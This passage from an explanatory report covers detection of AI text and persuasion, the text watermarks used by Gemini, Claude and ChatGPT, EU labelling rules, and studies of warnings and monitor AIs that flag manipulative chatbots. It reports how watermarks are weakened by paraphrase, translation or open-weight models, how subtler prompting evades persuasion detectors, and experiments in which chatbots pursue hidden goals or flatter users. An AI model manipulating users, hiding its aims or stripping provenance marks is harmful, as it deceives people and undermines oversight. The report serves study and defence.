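How much the limit matters today depends on the size of TV, which nobody has measured directly for current models, but the formula does give a minimum. Guo and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-5's scientific text, which requires a TV of at least 0.65. After GPT-5 had paraphrased the same texts, their best AUROC was 0.82, which requires a TV of at least 0.40. The machine text was therefore still clearly distinguishable from human text, but paraphrasing made it harder to identify. Training models to imitate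 people more closely would lower TV, while watermarking is designed to raise it by shifting the model's word choices.

### Recognising persuasion instead of authorship

Someone worried about propaganda may care less about who wrote a text than about whether it is meant to persuade. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion is harder for software to recognise when AI wrote it. The study used human texts, including news articles, diplomats' posts and Reddit arguments, that earlier researchers had labelled as persuasive or not. Four language models produced new versions of the persuasive ones, and the same models judged whether each text contained persuasion.

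How well a judge detected persuasion in AI-written text depended on the instructions given to the model that wrote it. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of persuasive texts that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. When a model paraphrased a human text, the score fell by only 0.67 percent on average. It rose by 5.33 percent when the model made the persuasion stronger and by 9.75 percent when the model wrote freely from a one-sentence summary, probably because models overdo persuasive language when asked for it. When the model was told to make the persuasion subtler and harder to detect, the score fell by 20.42 percent. The same pattern appeared in English and five other languages.

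This is good evidence that subtle persuasion can get past an automatic filter, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because the human originals were not attempts at concealment. A skilled writer asked to disguise the same arguments might lower the score as much. The study also did not measure whether the texts changed anyone's mind. A propagandist who tones down a message to avoid a filter may persuade fewer readers. In the eight-week chatbot trial, covert remarks persuaded fewer people than an open argument did.

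None of these tools checks whether a text is true. This matters little at a university, where the rule is about who did the work. But a platform that removed everything a detector flagged would delete accurate posts by people who use AI to write in a second language and leave up falsehoods written by humans.

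## Watermarks in text from Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

A watermark is a pattern that a chatbot's provider deliberately adds to the chatbot's text. As the chatbot writes, the provider uses a secret key to settle small choices between words, and anyone with the key can later test a text for the pattern. Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero instead depend on whatever differences remain between human and machine writing. Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, when European law began to require it.

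### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that build generative AI systems and put them on the market to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The mark can be invisible to readers. Companies have extra time to comply for systems they launched before that date.

Organisations and professionals who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to tell readers that a machine generated or altered it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, ordinary marketing and messages to individual clients do not automatically fall under this duty. Public reports on consumer safety, health or the economy are more likely to.

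Both duties have exceptions. Providers need not mark routine edits that leave the user's text substantially unchanged. Publishers need not label text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, finds it odd that a website can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label, while Claude marks text that it only proofread. The exception for publishers relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes, and the invented references in official reports from Canada and Australia suggest that reviewers sometimes miss them.

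The law leaves the choice of method to providers. In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, and about 190 organisations have signed it, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the code accepts watermarking as one way to mark content and commits signatories to offering a means of detection. The code sets no common test of how well a watermark works and requires no independent audit. The Commission can impose binding rules if it finds the code inadequate.

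### How SynthID-Text marks a text

A text watermark changes how software picks among the likely next tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and a random number normally decides between them. A watermark replaces that number with one computed from a key and the preceding words.

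SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, watermarks text by choosing each token through a tournament. Software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, then scores each one using a secret key and the preceding tokens. The scores look random to anyone without the key. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, and repeats this until one is left, which it adds to the text. Because the scores depend on the preceding words, "grey" may score high in one sentence and low in the next, so the chatbot does not use it more often overall.

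In one example, a single round has two draws and scores of 0 or 1, and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Both draws may produce the same word, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins | Winner's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The four cases are equally common. On average, "overcast" still wins half the time, as it would without a watermark. But the winner's score averages 0.625 instead of 0.5, and this increase is the watermark's signal.

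The same reasoning works for any set of probabilities. Two draws produce the same word with probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible words. The winner's score is then a single random score, which averages 1/2. If the draws differ, the winner has the higher of two random scores, which is 0 only when both are 0, so it averages 3/4. Together,

winner's average score = 1/2 × Σp² + 3/4 × (1 − Σp²) = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

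For two equally likely words, Σp² is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. When one word has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, Σp² is about 0.98 and the average is about 0.505.

To test a text, the detector recomputes the score of every token and takes the average. A person who writes without the key should average about 0.5. In 200 choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey", marked text would collect about 125 points and unmarked text about 100, and chance typically moves the unmarked total by about 7. In 200 choices where one word has a probability of 0.99, marked text would collect about 101 points, which no detector could distinguish from luck. It would take roughly 130,000 such choices to produce an equally clear gap. (These are rough calculations for a single round. The real system uses more rounds, which strengthen the signal where there is a choice, but a tournament between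 identical candidates has only one possible winner.)

Facts and computer code carry little watermark signal because they leave little choice of wording. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right as the next word. Code often has to be exact too, although comments and variable names leave some freedom. Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where a different token would make a statement false or break a program.

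An older method divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" at each step and raises the probability of the green words. This changes what the model tends to write, usually slightly. SynthID-Text has one setting that leaves the probabilities of any single response unchanged, as in the table, and a stronger setting that alters them. Even in the first setting, repeated answers to the same question become more alike when the key stays the same.

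### Where each company uses its watermark

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but did not release it. The company said in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it was prioritizing images and audio. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI also worried that even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag many texts at its scale, and that the burden would fall disproportionately on non-native speakers who use AI as a writing aid. OpenAI's current system, textGrain, also uses a key to influence which tokens the model chooses, within a budget that depends on how much choice the model has.

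| | Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Start | 2024 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Coverage | Google's consumer products | Supported models, worldwide | Eligible users in the EU |
| Who can test a text | No public tool | Approved organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 marks its text, and users cannot turn this off. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, by early December the company had added the watermark to many older models, back to Claude Opus 3, though some of these may not mark text reliably under non-standard settings.

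OpenAI chose a narrower rollout, announcing on 5 October that the textGrain watermark would reach ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that business customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn it on for some models anywhere in the world. A student using ChatGPT in Ohio today will therefore normally receive unmarked text.

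The companies also decide who may run the test. Anthropic's detector is open to eligible regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to some businesses that need to check their own output. OpenAI decides on each application individually, and its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Anyone can check images and audio with the public tool described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), but OpenAI has excluded text because of missed watermarks and false positives.

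There are good reasons to restrict access to watermark detectors and keys. With an unlimited public detector, someone could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared, and anyone who obtained the key could put Claude's watermark on text Claude didn't write. But the restriction also leaves an accused student dependent on the company that produced the evidence. Nemecek and colleagues point to experimental watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the provider can create, so the secrecy is partly a design choice.

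### How much text a detector needs

OpenAI tested textGrain on psychology text with a target false positive rate of 1 percent. It detected the watermark in about 80 percent of passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and in about 95 percent of passages twice as long. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where word choice is more constrained.

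Nemecek and colleagues found lower detection rates for SynthID-Text. They used Google's public code on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, also with a false positive rate of 1 percent. They detected 39 percent of prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400.

This does not prove that OpenAI's method is better, because the two tests used different models and texts. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector that averages the scores, whereas Google supplies one that learns from examples as well. OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the methods it compared, including SynthID-Text, but its announcement gives no figures for this. In both tests, longer passages were much easier to detect, so a watermark test works better on an essay than on the short social media comments that Chinese and Iranian operators wrote with ChatGPT.

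Detection hardly worked on code. Nemecek and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark, because the models had so little choice in what to write. Programs also tend to be short, and fewer than 1 percent of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

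Editing weakens the signal too. Rijo reports that detection of OpenAI's watermark fell to 17 percent when a quarter of the words changed. Context helps explain the steep fall. In textGrain, each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so a new word also disturbs the scores of the next four. If a quarter of the tokens change at random, only about 24 percent (0.75⁵) stay the same and still follow the same four tokens. This rough calculation treats each word as one token. Relying on fewer preceding tokens would make the watermark more robust, but it would also make false positives more likely with some keys.

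Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely but that a complete rewrite will. Published research on this type of watermark supports both points. Paraphrasing by another model greatly weakens the mark, and translation removes it. A theoretical result shows that someone who can rewrite a text repeatedly and judge its quality can remove any watermark without making the text worse. The result assumes both abilities, so it does not show that removal is always easy. Users can also remove a mark by accident, so a writer who thoroughly revises a chatbot's draft may leave less of a trace than one who pastes it in unchanged.

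### Objections from Claude's users

Google's watermark attracted little public attention in 2024, but Anthropic's caused an immediate outcry. Thousands of people discussed it online in August 2026, and the business press reported that some were cancelling their subscriptions. A program that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the complaints into four claims: that the watermark makes Claude's output worse, secretly identifies users, is easy to remove, and is impossible to escape.

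The most prominent complaint was about quality, especially for code. Anthropic replies that the watermark has no practical effect on quality and that its internal tests found no change in content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google's experiment with nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference between marked and unmarked answers. However, Google ran the experiment itself and published only the totals, and user ratings could miss subtle faults in code.

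Nemecek and colleagues tested this independently. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a watermarked answer, an unmarked one from the same random starting point, and a second unmarked one from a different starting point to show how much answers vary without a watermark. Adding the watermark changed the prose no more than changing the starting point did. It changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, by only 0.3 percent on average. A language model that compared the answers without knowing which was marked preferred the marked one 50.1 percent of the time for Gemma and 51.5 percent for Llama, with ties counted as half.

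The researchers also had the models write ten programs for each of 364 problems. Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8 percent of the time with the watermark and 61.4 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama's success rate fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent with the watermark, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the worry about quality was largely disproportionate. This is fair for prose, but about three more failures per hundred programs would matter to someone who writes code all day.

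The result may not apply to Claude, which is far more capable than either model. Anthropic has not published the strength of its watermark or how predictable a token must be before the watermark is switched off. Switching it off more often would protect code but make it harder to detect. Anthropic could settle the question with little effort by releasing matched answers from Claude with and without the watermark.

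**Tracing** is harder to check. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about the user, the organisation or the chat. The published version of SynthID-Text supports this, since it carries no message and its detector produces only a score. But a company could give each customer a different key, then identify the source of a text by finding the key that matches. Nobody outside the company could detect this from the text alone. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an audit of its keys could rule it out, and no body yet exists to conduct one.

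Anthropic says that its watermark adds no hidden characters, and people who examined Claude's text character by character found none. They had reason to suspect them, because users had discovered invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025. OpenAI called those a by-product of training.

The complaints that anyone can easily remove a watermark and that no one can escape it contradict each other. The research on editing is evidence against the strong form of both.

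The watermark could also make a person's own writing look machine-made. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that writes its own release and asks Claude to tidy or translate it. Anthropic responds that the mark exists only in the words Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas would probably not be detected. This follows from how the method works and largely answers the objection for proofreading. The concern remains for translation, where Claude chooses every word and the text carries a full watermark even though all the ideas are the author's.

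Nobody outside the companies knows how often a detector flags human writing that a chatbot has edited. A university that treats a watermark as proof of cheating could therefore punish students who wrote an essay in their first language and had Claude translate it. The bias that Liang and colleagues found in early detectors does not carry over directly, because a watermark test detects a pattern set by a key rather than simple vocabulary. But students who write in a second language may have more reason to ask a chatbot to edit or translate their work.

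### When a 1 percent error rate hides a bad key

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mathematical guarantee on a watermark's false positive rate is weaker than it sounds. Watermarks appear to offer this guarantee, which ordinary detectors cannot, because a person who has never seen the key can match its pattern only by luck, and a formula gives the probability of that.

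The formula usually gives a false-positive rate averaged over all the keys a company might have drawn, but the company draws one key and uses it on everything. Suppose 90 percent of keys never flag human writing and the other 10 percent flag a tenth of it. The average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 percent, or 1 percent, as advertised. However, a company that drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag one human text in ten for as long as it used that key.

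Bad keys arise because human texts share phrases. In the green-list method, the preceding word determines which words are green. If a key happens to put many common nouns on the green list that follows "the", almost every English text will look slightly marked. Using the four preceding words instead largely solves this for ordinary prose, since few four-word phrases recur often enough to matter. Code and standard licence notices repeat much longer passages, so some bad keys remain.

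Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 keys for each watermark and tested each key on up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5 percent of the texts when the target was 1 percent. On the worst collection, 14.7 percent of green-list keys were bad, compared with 4.5 percent for textGrain. Some textGrain keys had more than twice the intended error rate. OpenAI's detector is not public, so they rebuilt it from the company's technical report, and their version may differ from the real one. They also could not determine whether OpenAI's actual key is a good one.

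SynthID-Text had a different and larger problem. The detector that Google and Anthropic probably use has no formula for its error rate, so its operator runs it on a sample of unmarked texts and sets the cutoff so that it flags only 1 percent of them. This accounts for the key in use, but it works only if later texts resemble the sample. When Dao and colleagues set the cutoff on general web pages, practically no key was bad on other pages from the same source. On Python code, all 1,000 keys were bad, and the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the files.

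If a university ran such a detector on 300 student-written programs, it would wrongly flag more than 100. A company could avoid this by setting a separate cutoff for code, and Google or Anthropic may already do so. But the detector also failed on about half of the other collections, and its errors grew with the number of years between the sample and the tested text. No sample can represent all the essays, reviews, translations and news that people might submit. Code is the worst case for this kind of watermark, since Nemecek and colleagues found that even with a suitable cutoff, a test hardly separates marked programs from unmarked ones.

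For watermarks that do have a formula, Dao and colleagues propose a much stricter cutoff. To keep the overall risk at 1 percent, the company runs the test with a target of 0.0025 percent, which is 400 times lower. At that target, at most 0.5 percent of keys can flag more than 0.5 percent of human texts, because a larger share would push the average across keys above 0.5 percent × 0.5 percent, or 0.0025 percent. Adding the 0.5 percent risk of drawing one of these bad keys to the 0.5 percent risk of a false flag from a good one gives 1 percent.

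The price is that the detector misses more marked text. The table shows the share it caught in passages of 1,000 tokens.

| Watermark | Usual cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain (rebuilt) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Green lists | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| SynthID-Text, simple detector | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| GaussMark, an experimental method | 99.4% | 89.4% |

With the stricter cutoff, none of the keys for these watermarks was bad on any collection. The stricter cutoff misses few additional marked texts when the texts are long, so a university or court should prefer it. It misses more among short passages, where even the usual cutoff misses many. The correction needs an error formula that holds for any kind of text, so it does not work for SynthID-Text's sample-based detector. Dao and colleagues recommend against using such detectors where a false accusation would do serious harm.

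The risk of a false alarm also grows when someone tests a text for several companies' watermarks. Each company has its own key and detector, and there is no shared detection service. If three detectors each have an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a text with no watermark has about a 3 percent chance of triggering at least one.

### What a mark cannot show

A watermark doesn't show whether a text is true. If Claude gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, the answer carries the same kind of watermark as a correct one would. A watermark might still help an editor decide which texts to check first, and it could have prompted someone to look up the references in Deloitte's report. But an editor would have to check those references in the same way if a person had written the report.

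A watermark does not identify the author. Anthropic says its watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Someone may also have changed the text afterwards or combined it with other material. Abu-Fadel notes that a positive result from OpenAI's detector does not establish who wrote the text or how much a person edited it.

A missing watermark is even weaker evidence of where a text came from. Text without Claude's watermark may come from a person, from Gemini or ChatGPT, from an unmarked version of Claude, or from a marked version whose text was too short or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected. A watermark test could not have settled the Yale or Minnesota cases, because ChatGPT did not mark its text in 2024.

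Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermarking. Most watermarks are added when software picks the next token, and a person who runs a model on their own computer controls that software and can switch the watermark off. GaussMark builds the key into the model itself, which makes the mark harder to remove this way, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced that they use this method for text. A propagandist can therefore choose a model that leaves no mark. Watermarks are most useful for recognising text from people who are not trying to hide its source, such as a pupil or press officer, whose ordinary use of a commercial chatbot will often leave a mark.

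## Labels, warnings and other protection for people talking to chatbots

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI text and to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The second requirement protects people from persuasion only if they are more careful when they know. In the week before it took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether they are (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

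### An AI label and a statement of intent

The 1,500 British participants each rated a policy, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six turns and rated it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6-terra and argued for the policy, following the fact-based instructions that had worked best in the British *Science* experiments. The researchers introduced the chatbot as campaign outreach.

One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner repeated the message throughout. The last group's card also stated that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about which card a person had seen.

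| | No label | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support for the policy (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made no detectable difference to persuasion, and the data rule out an effect of more than about two points either way. People noticed the label, and 97.8 percent remembered it afterwards. But nearly everyone without a label also knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. A label might do more on a social media post, where readers often can't tell who wrote the text.

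Disclosing the intent cut the shift in opinion roughly in half. People who saw the disclosure looked harder for flaws in the arguments, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though no angrier. They did not leave early, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label. However, everyone had to complete two turns, so the experiment can't show how many would have ignored such a campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which chatbots had previously been especially persuasive.

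The disclosure mostly weakened accurate arguments, since an automated check like the one in the *Science* experiments rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's claims as accurate. A health agency that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination could therefore lose much of the chatbot's persuasive effect by disclosing its purpose. The agency might also lose goodwill, because people who saw the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

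Few campaigns would disclose their intent voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest following the EU's rules on political advertising, which already require advertisers to name their sponsors. They want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit, since a campaign could misstate its purpose.

### A general warning

A school, a browser or a public agency can give a general warning about chatbots, so the warning does not depend on a campaign's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

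Participants in the first experiment discussed housing with GPT-4.1. Those in the second discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side it would take. The chatbots argued against each person's initial view unless it was near the middle of the scale. In those cases, the researchers chose the direction at random.

The general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 45.9 percent. The average reduction was 48.1 percent when the more specific warning was included. Naming the chatbot's side made no detectable difference.

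The reduction looks smaller in points, averaging 2.1 on a 100-point scale, or a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people without a warning. Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each topic and type of appeal, and averaging those percentages weights the topics and appeals differently than averaging the changes in points. This makes the "about half" figure less certain than it sounds.

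The figure could also be too low. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Suppose attitudes changed by 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, and 2 points of each change came from this drift. The warning would then have reduced persuasion by two thirds (from 6 points to 2) rather than half.

General trust in AI did not fall detectably, but neither experiment compared accurate arguments with misleading ones, so the results don't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate had made it less persuasive mainly when it promoted conspiracy theories, whereas a warning to users may weaken any argument. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) acknowledges the same risk for an exercise in which people play the part of a model in training. The exercise reduced persuasion,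 but it might also make people less receptive to a chatbot that encourages physical activity.

### Why warnings about flattery did less

A June 2026 study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, seems to contradict these results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, and others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. Two further groups saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one group's warning also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

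The plain AI label again had no detectable effect. Both flattery warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them less inclined to use it again. But the warnings didn't make people much less sure that they had been in the right, or any more willing to apologise or make amends.

The evidence that the warnings failed is weaker than the title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The more detailed warning lowered people's sense of being right by 0.09, but the true reduction could plausibly be as large as 0.20. The study also had no group using a chatbot that didn't flatter, so nobody knows how much flattery raised people's sense of being right. If flattery had raised it by 0.2 standard deviations, a reduction of 0.09 would be nearly half of that, much as in the political experiments.

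If the difference is real, the most promising explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not reduce. They also suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, or may give people a false sense that they understand the system. But Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general, and it worked.

Another possible reason is that people who discount what a chatbot says fall back on what they already believed. If they discount an argument against their view on housing, they keep that view, which counts as resistance in the political experiments. But people who thought they were right in a quarrel before the chat may still think so afterwards, even if they discount the chatbot's praise for their behaviour.

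If this explanation is right, people should scrutinise a chatbot less when it takes their side. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who already supported the policy mentally argued against the chatbot much less, and disclosing its intent did not detectably change this. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, since people have less to argue with when they agree. A better test would randomly assign a chatbot to take the user's side or the other person's in the same quarrel, with and without a warning. If the explanation is right, the warning should make much more difference when the chatbot takes the other person's side.

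### A second AI that watches the conversation

A warning before a chat can't show people which replies to distrust, so several research groups have built a second AI that reads the conversation and alerts the user. The one in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is called a warden. After each chatbot message, it either stays silent or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences with one suggested action. It cannot block or change what the chatbot writes.

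They tested it with 120 people, who each made four decisions, two with an honest AI adviser and two with a manipulative one. In one decision, participants chose an investment fund with the help of an AI broker. The honest broker helped them find the best return, while the manipulative one pushed a worse fund that paid it a high fee.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a cartoon dog that barks beside the chat when software detects a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. Their system, DISARM, labels manipulative replies and lets users click to see the tactic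 and the goal behind it.

| System | What the researchers measured | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | Decisions that matched the hidden goal | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| AI Watchdog, alert can be dismissed | Manipulative suggestions followed | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| AI Watchdog, written reply required | Manipulative suggestions followed | 71.7% | 63.0% |
| DISARM | Shift in belief towards the hidden goal | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |

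Requiring a written reply to each alert had no detectable benefit. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it gives designers no reason to add the extra work. The alerts changed people's choices without making them better at spotting manipulation. Half of those without alerts chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who could dismiss the alert. Of all participants, 80 percent never flagged a manipulative message.

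DISARM had the largest effect partly because it used information that a real monitoring system would lack. The manipulative chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the alerts were based on that choice. When Smith and colleagues had a model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with two researchers barely more often than chance, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other. The fall from 15.3 to 3.3 points therefore shows what alerts might achieve if detection were nearly perfect.

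False alarms are the main drawback. In the two AI Watchdog groups that saw alerts, the software raised about four alerts per person on the 18 messages that were not meant to be manipulative. Human judges found manipulation in 2 percent of a sample of these messages. The warden sometimes mistook an honest discussion of a job candidate's weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. When advisers were honest, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warden than without it.

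Suppose 10 of every 1,000 conversations involve a manipulative chatbot. At the rates Wachowiak and colleagues measured, a warden would prevent three or four bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. This is a rough calculation that does not appear in the paper. Manipulation may do more damage than excessive caution, though, and some of the caution was harmless. For example, people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder often offered to upload the file it needed.

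A watcher could be useful for risky decisions, such as investments, before it is accurate enough for everyday chats. People may start to ignore frequent alerts, as they do with other security warnings. Smith and colleagues add that alerts could reassure people who would be safer leaving the conversation.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the watcher "a second layer of persuasion" because whoever runs it could also use its alerts to steer people. A chatbot company that ran its own watcher would have a reason to overlook promotion of its products. The watcher also reads every message, so its operator could learn which users are easiest to influence. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that the watcher might be biased against some groups or values.

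Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend independent audits and software that runs on the user's own device. Their prototype ran on a server, but simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a small model may be enough. With language models playing the users, manipulative chatbots reached their goals in 34.7 percent of conversations without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak warden and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. Gemma-3-4b, which can run on an ordinary laptop, was one of the two small models tested that best balanced protecting users with avoiding false alarms. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did.

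### Persuasion in companies' safety frameworks

Labels and alerts leave it to users to resist a persuasive chatbot. Developers can also test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

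OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025 version) does not include persuasion among the three areas it tracks. OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now handles persuasion outside the framework, through measures including the Model Spec (its guide to how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had also left persuasion off its secondary list of risks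 to research. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the original framework because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction in September 2025 by adding a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. (Winsome Marketing quotes this definition but mistakenly attributes it to OpenAI.) The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, also names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers of the most powerful models should assess. OpenAI's main framework no longer tracks this kind of risk, but the company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples.

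The evidence partly supports OpenAI's decision to treat persuasion differently from biological weapons. The effects of a single conversation fade, hidden remarks barely changed opinions in the eight-week trial, and most influence operations struggle to attract an audience. These findings suggest that harm from persuasion builds gradually, so a company has time to notice and correct it.

But a company can correct a problem only if it has measured the problem. Rules against political manipulation would not have revealed that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an earlier one, as the *Science* experiments did. Such rules also give OpenAI no way to control an open-weight model after release, so that kind of model should be tested before anyone can download it. Testing need not delay a release for long, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr collected all their responses in six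 days.
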